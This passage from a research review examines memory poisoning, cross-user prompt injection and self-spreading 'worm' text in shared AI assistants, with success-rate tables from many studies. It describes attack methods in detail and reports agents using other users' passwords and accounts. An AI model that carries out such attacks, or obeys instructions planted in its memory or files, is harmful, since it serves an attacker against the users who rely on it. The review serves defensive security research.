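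Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent described earlier; RAP, a shopping agent; and an agent they built to answer multiple-choice exam questions. For each row of the table they ran nine experiments, each with a different target, such as a particular patient number. An experiment usually mixed 15 attack questions in random order among 50 questions from ordinary users. The injection rate is the share of attack questions that produced the intended false reasoning. The researchers then asked 30 new questions about the target, and the attack success rate is the share that the agent answered with the false reasoning. The exam tests used 10 attack questions, 30 ordinary ones and 10 test questions.

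| Agent and data | Model | What the attacker swaps | Injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital records | GPT-4 (2023) | One patient for another | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU intensive-care records | GPT-4 | One drug for another | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, simulated web shop | GPT-4 | One product for another | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, simulated web shop | GPT-4o (2024) | One product for another | 99.3% | 98.9% |
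| Exam agent, MMLU questions | GPT-4 | The right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam agent, MMLU questions | GPT-4o | The right answer for a wrong one | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of injections and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. On questions that didn't mention the target, average performance fell by less than 2 percentage points for the hospital and shopping agents, but by 10 points for the exam agent. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

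But these stores were small, and much of their content came from the attacker. EHRAgent began with four legitimate records, and the other two agents began with none. In the patient experiments, each of the 15 attack questions had one full version and four shortened ones, so the attacker could add up to 75 records while the ordinary users added 50. A single user of a busy hospital system would rarely contribute such a large share of the records in its memory.

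### How legitimate records weaken the attack

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions while keeping the attack the same. With the MIMIC-III records, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary questions to 31.1% with 100. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% with the intensive-care records, and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the web shop. They suggest the MIMIC-III rate fell further because the questions are short and look much alike whichever patient they concern, so harmless records about other patients can outrank the false ones in the search.

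*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) re-tested the attack and found a much sharper fall. The researchers used a health-records agent with one pair of patients, one question about the length of a hospital stay and 50 wordings of the false explanation. They began with an empty store and two attack questions, then repeated the attack on a store with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

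| Store and number of examples retrieved | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty at first, up to 3 retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records, 3 retrieved | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records, 5 retrieved | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27% |

In the first row, every example the agent retrieved came from the attacker. Once the store held correct records about the same patient, the search ranked them above the attacker's. It ranked saved questions by how many single-character edits would turn them into the new question, and the attacker's questions were longer and contained a second patient number. Increasing the attack questions from two to four made no significant difference when the agent retrieved three examples. Retrieving more examples helped the attacker, because the search then also returned weaker matches. The last two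 rows use four attack questions. If the researchers reset the store for each wording, it held only ten records at that point, so an agent that retrieved ten examples retrieved every record.

This re-test was easier to resist than the original attack because the attacker's saved questions still contained part of the false explanation. MINJA continues until it has saved a plain question that matches the victim's. The number of trials is also unclear. A rate of 6.67% can't come from 50 trials, since three successes would be 6% and four would be 8%. The simplest fraction that fits is one success in 15. The fall from 62% is too large to dismiss, but the exact new rate is uncertain.

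Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital store with millions of records would be very hard to poison, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Of the six records, only the two about the same patient competed with the poison. A million records about other patients may give little protection to someone whose file nobody has asked about before, especially if the search gives weight to the patient number.

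A larger re-run also found MINJA weaker than in the original tests. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) loaded 2,000 legitimate records into the memory of a personal, a medical and a financial agent. The table gives MINJA's success rates with GPT-4o-mini for a store that keeps text unchanged and for three systems that extract or rewrite it.

| Memory system | Personal | Medical | Financial |
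|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept as it arrives | 45% | 6% | 29% |
| A-MEM | 26% | 11% | 17% |
| LangMem | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Mem0 | 3% | 3% | 14% |

Wang and colleagues explain that the rewriting systems often drop part of MINJA's chain of reasoning or split it into separate entries, so a later search no longer returns the whole chain. The agents, data and questions differ from those in the original experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the fuller store.

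The same researchers designed an attack to survive rewriting. It ties a false claim to an invented name in a single statement, because memory systems tend to keep names unchanged and store closely connected facts together. The attacker also tunes the name so that searches for any text containing it find the planted record. When later requests contained the name, the attack succeeded in 77–95% of cases across the three rewriting systems. A single planted record remained the top search result for more than 95% of such requests as the number of legitimate records grew from 1,000 to 7,000.

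A full store therefore protects against text that has to outrank similar records to be retrieved, but not against text written to rank first in a particular search. The latter works only if somebody uses the invented name. A colleague is unlikely to type it by chance, so the attacker might have to place it in a document that the colleague asks the assistant to read. Wang and colleagues list shared workplace assistants among the possible targets, but their experiments don't simulate a separate attacker and victim.

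### One hostile message in a team conversation

In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured cross-user poisoning in shared conversations, where the attacker's text doesn't have to be retrieved by a search. They also demonstrated it on two live products.

The framework turns single-user tasks into conversations among several users. The airline environment has 50 tasks and 3 attacks. Two travellers share each task, and one of them may know the booking number that the other needs. The workspace environment, with email, calendars and files, has 40 tasks and 6 attacks, and the Slack environment has 21 tasks and 5 attacks. Pairing every task with every attack in its environment gives 495 combinations. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) plays the ordinary users, each of whom sees only the messages about their own task, while the agent sees everything.

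The attacker sends a limited number of messages and then stops, at turn t₀. The goal is to make the agent carry out a chosen sequence of tool calls, M, such as sending an email to a certain address. Let W(t) be the agent's record of tool calls and their results at turn t. The attack succeeds if:

there is an ordinary user u and a turn t > t₀ such that the agent is serving u at turn t and the actions in W(t) match M.

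The definition excludes cases in which the agent merely agrees to the attacker's rule or follows it only for the attacker. The attack success rate in the table is the share of ordinary users' tasks in which the agent performed the attacker's actions. Each session had one attack and one ordinary task. All four models are from 2025.

| Model | Airline | Workspace | Slack | Average | Average with input filter |
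|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 45.0% | 81.9% | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.7% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 47.3% | 6.2% | 3% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 79.5% | 95.2% | 84.9% | 56.3% |

Patlan and colleagues also ran sessions that combined one attack with five ordinary tasks, to see whether the agent would keep following the planted rule. Their counts for the three environments add up to 103 sessions per model.

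| Model | At least one task affected | Four or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 44 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 103 | 87 | 66 |

With Sonnet 4, the attack affected every session and usually most of the tasks in it. With the two smaller GPT models, most of the affected sessions had fewer than four affected tasks.

Failures clustered here as they did in MemoryDojo. In the workspace environment, GPT-4.1 performed the attacker's actions in 96 of 240 tasks, or 40%. If the tasks had failed independently, about 92% of sessions would have had at least one failure:

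1 − (1 − 0.40)⁵ ≈ 0.92

The observed share was 62.5%, or 30 of 48 sessions. After following the rule for one person, the agent was therefore more likely than average to follow it for the next. Some of this clustering may be because the six workspace attacks differ in strength. The number of independent sessions may also be smaller than it looks, since every workspace count for all four models is a multiple of three.

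In these sessions the agent often went on applying the attacker's rule, but it could still see the message containing that rule throughout the conversation. The results therefore don't show that the rule would survive a summary of the conversation or carry over to a new one.

### Did the models confuse one user with another?

Patlan and colleagues compared cross-user poisoning with ordinary indirect prompt injections, which arrive in tool results. On the Slack tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed 1% of the ordinary injections, while cross-user poisoning succeeded in 98% of cases (another table in the paper gives 95.2%). For GPT-4.1, the rates were 1.9% and 82%. On the workspace tasks, neither model followed any ordinary injections, but cross-user poisoning succeeded in 77% of cases with Sonnet 4 and 45% with GPT-4.1.

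The researchers attribute this to models learning to distinguish broad roles, such as operator, user and assistant, but not the individual people who share the user role. An assistant can ignore a command in a web page by treating the page as data, but a team assistant can't ignore its users in the same way, because its job is to take instructions from several people. If it loses track of which instructions belong to which user's task, it can apply Alice's rule to Bob's request.

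This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from another explanation. The attacker's message gave an instruction under another user's name, but it also contained forged turns that appeared to come from the system, the assistant itself and its long-term memory. It presented the rule as an order from the organisation that applied to all users. A model that kept perfect track of every user could still have obeyed because it mistook the rule for an administrator's policy. Such a model would be wrong about who has authority over the assistant without mixing up Alice and Bob.

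Ye and colleagues compared plain and disguised commands in web pages, with no second user involved, and found that disguise alone can produce a large gap. The ordinary injections in MURMUR were standard templates from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, and had worked well when the benchmark was released. Patlan and colleagues themselves regard prompt injection as unsolved in general. The 1% is therefore Sonnet 4's result on familiar templates and doesn't show how it would handle a new injection written for the purpose.

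Patlan and colleagues also cite GPT-4.1's performance without an attacker as evidence that it struggles to keep several tasks apart. On Slack it completed 76.2% of tasks when given one at a time, 85.7% with two at once and 71.4% with five. In the other two environments, its completion rate was 4 to 6 percentage points lower with five tasks than with one. Having several tasks in one conversation does seem to cause some confusion, but it can't explain most of the attack's success, because GPT-4.1 already performed the attacker's actions in 82% of Slack cases when the session contained only one ordinary task.

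GPT-4.1-nano's results also fit this explanation poorly. If the attack worked mainly because models failed to separate users, we would expect nano, the weakest model, to do worst, but the attack succeeded in only 3% of its Slack cases. Nano completed only about half of the honest Slack tasks when given three at once, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions reliably.

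A better test would give the agent an identically worded rule from a tool result, from the person it is serving and from a colleague. It would also compare a rule that a user sets for everyone with one she sets only for herself. MURMUR is good evidence that one participant can control what an agent does for others, but without these comparisons it is weak evidence about why this happens.

MINJA can work even against a model that is excellent at telling users apart, because the saved records don't show who asked each question. In MURMUR the names are visible, but only as text in the conversation, so the attacker can write a false name as easily as a false rule.

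### Screening what users type

Because a hostile user writes directly to the assistant, the operator could screen each message before the assistant reads it. Patlan and colleagues tried a filter from the security company ProtectAI, a small model trained to recognise prompt injections. It lowered the average success rate of attacks by a little over a third for GPT-4.1 and by a third for Sonnet 4 (last column of the MURMUR table). They calculated these rates by removing the attacks the filter flagged. A real attacker could reword a blocked message and try again, which might make the filter less effective.

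A stricter filter that flagged every instruction would also flag the ordinary ones that users give a team assistant all day. Dong and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked GPT-4o to judge messages from the MINJA experiments. With a prompt that described the patient-swapping trick, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack messages for the MIMIC-III records, but none of the attacks on the shopping and exam agents. With a general prompt that asked about any potential risk, it caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

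The general prompt did better on the intensive-care records, where it caught 121 of 135 attack messages and flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. With the shopping agent, it flagged no harmless messages but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. Screening may therefore be useful where normal questions follow a narrow pattern and the attack stands out from it. Neither study tested an attacker who adapted to the filter.

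### Evidence from models of 2026

No one seems to have repeated MINJA or MURMUR with a separate attacker and victim on models released in 2026. Of the attacks tested on such models, the invented-name attack by Wang and colleagues is the most similar to MINJA. When Mem0 wrote the memories and the model only answered requests, the attack succeeded in 85% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6.

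The results were different in Hermes (HERMES in Dash and colleagues' paper), an agent whose model also helps decide what to save. Wang and colleagues typed a harmful medical recommendation as if it were the user's own preference, then asked related questions in a new session.

| Model in Hermes (all 2026) | Poison stored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
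| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |

Opus 4.6 seldom saved the recommendation, but dividing the two rates suggests that it followed about 60% of what it saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. If separate summarising software writes a team assistant's memory, the assistant may therefore lose much of the protection that a cautious model provides.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents CarryoverBench, a benchmark that covers more recent models but doesn't test one user attacking another either. The attacker is an outsider who plants text in an email, web page or other resource and then disappears, and the later sessions belong to the same user's assistant. The benchmark has 101 attacks in 12 everyday settings, such as banking and code review. In 36 of them, the planted text has to enter a memory file, which the agent software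 Nanobot loads in full at the start of each session. The researchers then made the same related request in five new sessions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Text stored, out of 36 | Acted on in at least one later session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 24 | 19 |

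In another 30 attacks, the text had to enter a list of scheduled tasks that the agent carries out while the user is away. GPT-5.4 stored the text in 1 of them and Qwen3-235B in 28. The remaining 35 attacks had to work immediately.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the text stored, because the agents usually act on it afterwards. GLM-5 is an exception, as it often asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address and dropped the action when no confirmation came. The evidence is thin for the models that best resisted storing the text. GPT-5.4 acted on every text it stored, but it stored only four across both kinds of attack.

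The success rate didn't decline steadily over the five sessions, but each session began with the same files and the same request. In MemoryDojo, where the tasks kept changing, the effect of the poison faded in most systems. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their rates for the memory file as an upper limit on the rates with varied requests.

They also tried three written safeguards on Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B. Marking the stored files as untrusted lowered the overall success rate of the memory and scheduled-task attacks from 16.7% to 3.0% for Sonnet 4.6, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3-235B. Almost all of the improvement came from the models storing less planted text, and Sonnet 4.6 still acted on both of the texts it did store. General advice to treat saved text with caution helped Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, but Qwen3-235B then stored planted text in its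 memory file in 30 cases instead of 24. When the researchers told the agents that they could inspect and correct their own files, no agent removed or changed an entry in the later sessions.

If a team's assistant kept a single memory file like Nanobot's, a rule planted in it would enter every member's session, just as a rule in Letta's core memory enters every session of one user.

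## Experiments on colleagues who affect one another without meaning to

A shared assistant can give Bob a wrong answer because of something true and sensible that Alice told it. Organisations that share memory accept this risk because agents often work better when they can draw on other people's experience.

The memory experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of the benefit. It used a code repository with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. In five trials with each of two models, agents in a new session always chose the wrong module without the team's note and never chose it with the note.

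### What agents gain from other users' experience

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a memory system for organisations where each employee has a separate assistant. It shares procedures among the assistants but keeps personal preferences private. A shared procedure for ordering food might include a check for allergies, and each assistant then looks up its own user's allergies. The software that writes the procedures has instructions to replace any one user's details with placeholders.

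The researchers compared ShareMem with the same agent using only its own user's preferences and experience. Across four models, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps on recorded web pages by 2.4–4.1 percentage points. It raised the success rate on delivery, shop and travel tasks by 1.3–2.5 points, and a coding score by 0.2–2.9 points out of 100.

These gains shrink when users' own histories already include relevant experience. In the main web test, no user had experience of the websites in their tasks, and Qwen 3.6-27B gained 4.1 points. When the researchers redistributed the same experience so that users had already seen the website in about half of their tasks, the gain fell to 1.3 points. It disappeared when users had seen nearly all the websites.

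The benefit of sharing also depends on the quality of the shared experience. In another test with Qwen, sharing gave an advantage of 4.7 points when the procedures came from human demonstrations, but only 0.3 points when they came from agents' own attempts, which included mistakes. A colleague's poor procedures can therefore cancel most of the benefit of sharing, even when the two users' preferences don't conflict.

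In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) found larger gains with five simulated users and seven agents. Compared with no memory, a single store shared by everyone raised the pass rate by 11.5 points, while separate stores for each user-agent pair raised it by 4.3 points. But most of the later tasks had already come up in the first round, so an agent could often reuse a colleague's solution. In a separate test on tasks that nobody had tried before, the single store raised the pass rate by 5.5 points.

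### When preferences reach the wrong user

In the same study, users also had preferences about a summary document, such as its filename and date format. With their own users' memories, agents followed 76–95% of these preferences on new tasks. With another user's personal memories, they followed only 21–33%, though their task pass rate stayed about the same. An organisation that measured only task completion would have missed the change.

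Hu and colleagues looked for individual mistakes of this kind. They tested a variant of ShareMem that also retrieved other users' preferences. The variant labelled each preference with its source and told the agent that other users' preferences were only weak hints. It reserved seven of the ten places in each search result for the current user's preferences. Without these reserved places, the search returned fewer than two of the user's own preferences on average.

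The labels and instructions did not prevent every mistake. One user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had once ordered the same drink that way. In another case, the agent bought a business-class ticket for someone who should have flown economy. A coding agent put "chx" in a function name because of another programmer's rule.

To count such cases, the researchers examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. They counted a failure if the agent used a specific value from another user, the current user's preferences did not support that value, and using it broke the failed requirement. Qwen screened the failures and then judged each suspected case three more times. It confirmed 235 of 6,809 service failures (3.45%) and 166 of 4,904 coding failures (3.38%) in all three judgments.

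These percentages leave out successful tasks. The service test had 771 tasks, which four models each attempted three times, so the 235 cases are about 2.5% of all 9,252 attempts. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked how many cases the screening missed, or lower, because the same model made every judgement. In the coding test, the rates varied widely between models, from 0.3% of failures for DeepSeek v4-flash to 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B.

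### How one definition of "last year" changes another answer

In their *No Attacker Needed* experiments, Yang, Li and colleagues studied systems with less separation between users, using EHRAgent's shared store and MURMUR's shared Slack conversation.

Suppose that on 7 October 2026 Alice asks EHRAgent how many patients the hospital admitted last year, and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent writes a database query that counts admissions since 7 October 2025. Alice gets the right answer, and the software saves her question with the code.

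Later that day, Bob asks how many patients the hospital admitted last year, meaning the calendar year 2025. His question is very similar to Alice's, so the search retrieves her record. The agent copies the date range from her code and counts patients from the wrong period.

The two periods overlap by only 12 weeks, so if admissions are steady, more than three quarters of the patients in Bob's figure should not be counted. But both periods are a year long, so his total will be close to the correct one, and he has no reason to doubt it.

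Yang, Li and colleagues sort such carry-over into three types, although a single case can belong to more than one:

| Type | What carries over | Example from the hospital agent | Example from Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What a term means | Microbiology cultures count as lab tests | The general channel is only for official announcements |
| Transformation | How to process or present a result | Report a count only as "zero" or "nonzero" | End every summary with an action item |
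| Procedural | How to carry out a task | Count each patient once, however often they had a procedure | Skip messages with links when counting activity |

After the "nonzero" request, a colleague who asked how often another patient had visited received "nonzero" instead of 1. In Slack, a user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was the general channel. The agent posted it in a smaller one because of the earlier rule about announcements.

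### Running the same task with and without the earlier user

The researchers ran each later task twice. In the notation used earlier, S is the store before Alice's interaction, and S⁺ is the store after the system has written that interaction to it. Bob's request stays the same:

- Without Alice: answer = f(Bob, request, R(S, Bob, request))
- With Alice: answer = f(Bob, request, R(S⁺, Bob, request))

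If the agent answers correctly from the original store, S, but not from S⁺, which includes the addition, then the addition is the likely cause of the error. The contamination rate is the share of later runs that changed in this way. For the hospital databases, the researchers compared the agent's answer with the known correct one. For Slack, they used GPT-4o (2024) to judge whether the agent had followed the earlier user's rule. The agents in all the tests also ran on GPT-4o.

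| Type | MIMIC-III hospital records | eICU intensive-care records | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

The researchers suggest that transformation rules had little effect in Slack because formatting rarely makes a message incorrect. This explanation doesn't fit the scoring well, since the judge looked for the earlier rule whether or not it did any harm. The agent may instead have applied formatting rules to other people's tasks less often.

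It may also be due to chance. The tests paired each of 34 rules with up to three later tasks and ran each pair three times. The percentages are consistent with a total of 92 pairs, only five of which tested transformation rules in Slack. The repeat runs add little information when the model's settings make its answers nearly identical.

Another weakness of the hospital comparison is that the store without Alice lacks her whole question, not just her special rule. Some failures might therefore have come from having one more example to copy, whatever it contained. A third run, with Alice's question but without her rule, would separate the two effects.

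### Why these are not everyday rates

The researchers wrote the rules themselves so that each would cause a detectable error when the agent applied it to someone else. They chose later tasks related to the rules and kept only those that the agent completed correctly without the rules. The results therefore do not show that shared memory will spoil more than half of the answers an organisation gets from its assistant.

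The researchers also made retrieval of the new record very likely. EHRAgent's store held four records before the earlier user's question and five after it, and the agent retrieved four of the five. The researchers chose similar earlier and later questions, so they expected the search to return the new record. In a store with thousands of records, the search would often return other records instead.

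The rates therefore estimate how often GPT-4o goes wrong when a colleague's unsuitable rule is almost certainly in front of it. An everyday rate also depends on how often that situation arises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in 50 conflicts with a colleague's stored rule, that the system retrieves the rule for half of those requests, and that the agent then misapplies it 60% of the time:

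0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006

That is about six wrong answers per thousand requests. Nobody appears to have measured the first two numbers in a working organisation.

Some evidence comes from real use. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, built a benchmark from 50 Chinese group chats that included a deployed assistant. Members complained, among other things, that the assistant had ignored a constraint someone had stated or used information the group had since replaced. The researchers turned these complaints into scoring rules but did not report how often each problem occurred.

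On their benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) with the full chat history scored 0.505 on requests that depended on one earlier fact and 0.303 on those with conflicting facts. In one trip-planning group, for instance, the departure date had changed from 1 May to 30 April, and a good reminder had to use the new date. The scores cover many aspects of a reply, so the difference between them is not a contamination rate, but it does show that newer models still have trouble deciding which of a group's statements applies.

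### Whose account the agent uses

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent acts on something that belongs to another user. They used passwords because Alice's password clearly shouldn't be used for Bob, whereas it can be hard to decide whether her definition should apply to him. They ran their experiments in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 fictional users and working versions of apps such as email and shopping.

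Security researchers call an agent that uses Alice's authority on Bob's behalf a confused deputy. So and colleagues split the chance of harm into three parts:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(change | use)

Exposure means another user's password reaches the agent's context. Use means the agent acts in that person's account, and change means something in the account is different afterwards. Measuring change misses some harm, such as the agent reading someone's email.

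The researchers put 763 logins from all the users into one store and gave the agent the five notes that best matched each task. These notes included another user's password for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, but agents rarely used these passwords. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

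Agents made far more mistakes when the only password for an app in memory belonged to someone other than the user. The researchers set up this situation in 35 tasks and varied only the wording around the password. In the "record" version, they listed the login under a heading that attributed it to the user's own previous sessions. In the "session note" version, they wrote that an earlier session had logged in with it. The table shows in how many of the 35 runs the agent acted in the other person's account.

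| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner tag at the end | Session note, no owner | Session note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only in whether each note names the account's owner, for example by saying that the earlier session was "for Norman Smith". Across these runs and 30 earlier tasks on two of the models, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused 17 of 35 notes without an owner's name and none with one, so the agents were not just comparing names with email addresses.

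A tag at the end of a record worked less well than the owner's name at the start. With the tag, DeepSeek still used the other person's account in 23 runs and Sonnet in 28, compared with 4 and 3 when the name came first. The two formats also differed in punctuation, so position may not explain the whole difference.

The owner's name has to be correct. When the researchers wrote in the session notes that the current user owned the other person's account, DeepSeek misused the account in 13 runs and Sonnet in 19. Memory software should therefore take the owner's name from the login system, which identifies who is using the assistant, and not let a model infer it from the conversation.

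When the memory held only the user's own passwords, however, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks with notes that named the owner than with no memory. The agents often looked up the password again instead of using the stored one.

The misuse rates in the table come from a deliberately risky setup, and most of the notes came from templates. When the user's own password was also present, misuse of the unlabelled record fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet. The researchers also chose their main comparison after collecting most of the data. Still, naming the owner had a large effect, which appeared again when they repeated the test.

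It is less clear how much an owner's name would help with a rule such as Alice's definition of "last year". A password belongs to one account, so the owner's name shows who may use it. Alice's name on a definition shows who gave it, but Bob may work on the same report and need the same definition. A useful label would also have to state which report or project the rule was for. Labels may also not be enough, since agents in ShareMem's audit sometimes applied other users' preferences even though each one carried a source label.

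### Mistakes that filters and success checks miss

A security filter that looks for malicious text won't catch Alice's definition, because the definition isn't malicious. A useful filter would have to check whether the definition applies to Bob, which depends on Bob's task as well as on Alice's words.

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* shows a related limit of judging stored text alone. In this 2026 study, summaries of toxic conversations passed a toxicity classifier, yet agents that received them wrote more toxic replies than agents that received neutral summaries. The original conversations were harmful, so this isn't an example of innocent contamination.

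The absence of malicious wording also makes a suspicious entry hard to investigate. A hostile colleague could store the same definition of "last year" to distort Bob's report, and the text and the wrong answer would be the same as in the innocent case. An investigator would need other evidence to tell sabotage from an honest explanation.

Users may not notice the mistake either. The agent was more likely to mislead them with the intensive-care records, where almost all of the failures that Yang, Li and colleagues observed were confident wrong answers. With the more complex MIMIC-III database, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, often because the altered code did not run. The overall failure rate there was 59.6%, so about 35% of runs ended in a wrong answer and about 24% in a visible failure.

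Automatic checks can miss serious errors too. A study by So and colleagues found 29 runs that passed AppWorld's official test even though the agent had used another person's account. In one, Andrew asked for a pair of earbuds. The agent bought them from Katie's account, with her saved card, and had them sent to her address. The run passed all nine parts of the test because the agent had ordered the right product and no part checked who had paid.

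*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system and warns that a shared memory store can amplify incorrect or outdated guidance. It recommends treating retrieved memories as advice and requiring human approval for important changes. Approval would have helped Andrew, who could have seen Katie's name on the order. It would have helped Bob only if the agent had shown him the dates it used to count the patients.

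## Experiments on spread between private assistants through ordinary files

Separate memories would keep Alice's definition of "last year" out of Bob's searches, but her assistant can still pass text to his through the files they exchange. Bob's assistant could then spread that text further by copying it into a document for Carol.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the most direct test of this route. It simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant. Each move from a file into an assistant's memory counts as one hop, so the assistant that reads the attacker's own file is at hop 1.

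### What each hop requires

Suppose an attacker gives Alice a report that praises a certain supplier and tells the reader to repeat the praise in future documents. The text reaches Bob's assistant in a form that can travel further only if all of these steps succeed:

1. Alice's assistant reads the report and saves both the preference for the supplier and the instruction to pass it on.
2. Both are still in its memory when Alice asks for a new document, perhaps on another subject.
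3. The assistant brings them back into its context and writes a usable copy into the new document.
4. Alice sends the document to Bob without removing the copy, and Bob asks his assistant to read it.
5. Bob's assistant also saves both parts.

If Bob's assistant saves only the preference, its recommendations may change, but it has no instruction to write the preference into unrelated documents. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among AI agents, found that text without clear instructions to pass it on died out because agents stopped repeating it. An honest note, such as Alice's definition of "last year", contains no such instruction, so it is less likely to spread far, though it can still reach Bob in a report that uses the definition.

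### Earlier experiments with other channels

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that work together in one application and send each other messages. Their attack text told each agent to copy that text into the next message. They tested GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023). When each agent saw only part of the message history, text that did not copy itself rarely got beyond two agents, while self-copying text could pass along longer chains.

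*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tested spread through email. An email assistant automatically stores incoming messages and searches them when it drafts a new one. If an old message contains planted text, the assistant may copy it into the draft, and the recipient's assistant then stores it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiments used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The attack reached a new assistant about once in every five model-generated emails. A later version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reported that each affected email client affected 20 others within one to three days. The researchers ran the 2024 tests in a laboratory on an application they had built, so the tests show that an email worm is possible but not that one has spread through a public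 email service.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw agents through group chats. An affected agent sent new members the attack text, a link to it, or a recommendation to install a skill that contained it. Each of 2,250 trials tested whether a new agent would save the text in its instruction file, carry out the attacker's command after a restart and pass the text on. All three happened in 63% of trials overall, from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

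In separate tests capped at five hops, chains averaged 4.8 hops with skills, 4.1 with links and 3.0 when each agent had to write out the text itself. The written instructions became vaguer with each copy, whereas a link or skill always delivered the original text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also identifies summarising and paraphrasing as obstacles to this kind of spread.

### Thirty-six simulated workplaces and households

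In the email and group-chat attacks, the software stored incoming messages automatically or the agents contacted each other. Neither was possible in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 people each. The simulations covered work such as customer support and healthcare operations, and private matters such as running a home. Each person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own files and memory. Over 10 to 20 time steps, a fixed schedule determined who asked an assistant to read, write or edit which file.

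One assistant in each group began with a poisoned file. The attacker's goals came from the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues and ranged from a false preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The researchers used 12 other groups to develop the instructions for saving and passing on a goal, then fixed them before testing on the 36 unseen groups, where only the goal changed. All the assistants in a group used the same model, and the researchers ran each group twice per model.

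The main experiment also relied on a web service run by the attacker. The attack text instructed each assistant to send its finished documents to this service, which inserted a full copy of the attack text and returned them. An assistant had to remember only the goal and a short set of instructions, because the service repaired any damage to the rest.

The table gives the results with the service. The "saved" columns show the average share of assistants in a group. The hop columns show the share of runs in which the attacker's goal reached at least that hop.

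| Model | Saved the goal | Also saved how to pass it on | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 85% | 73% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

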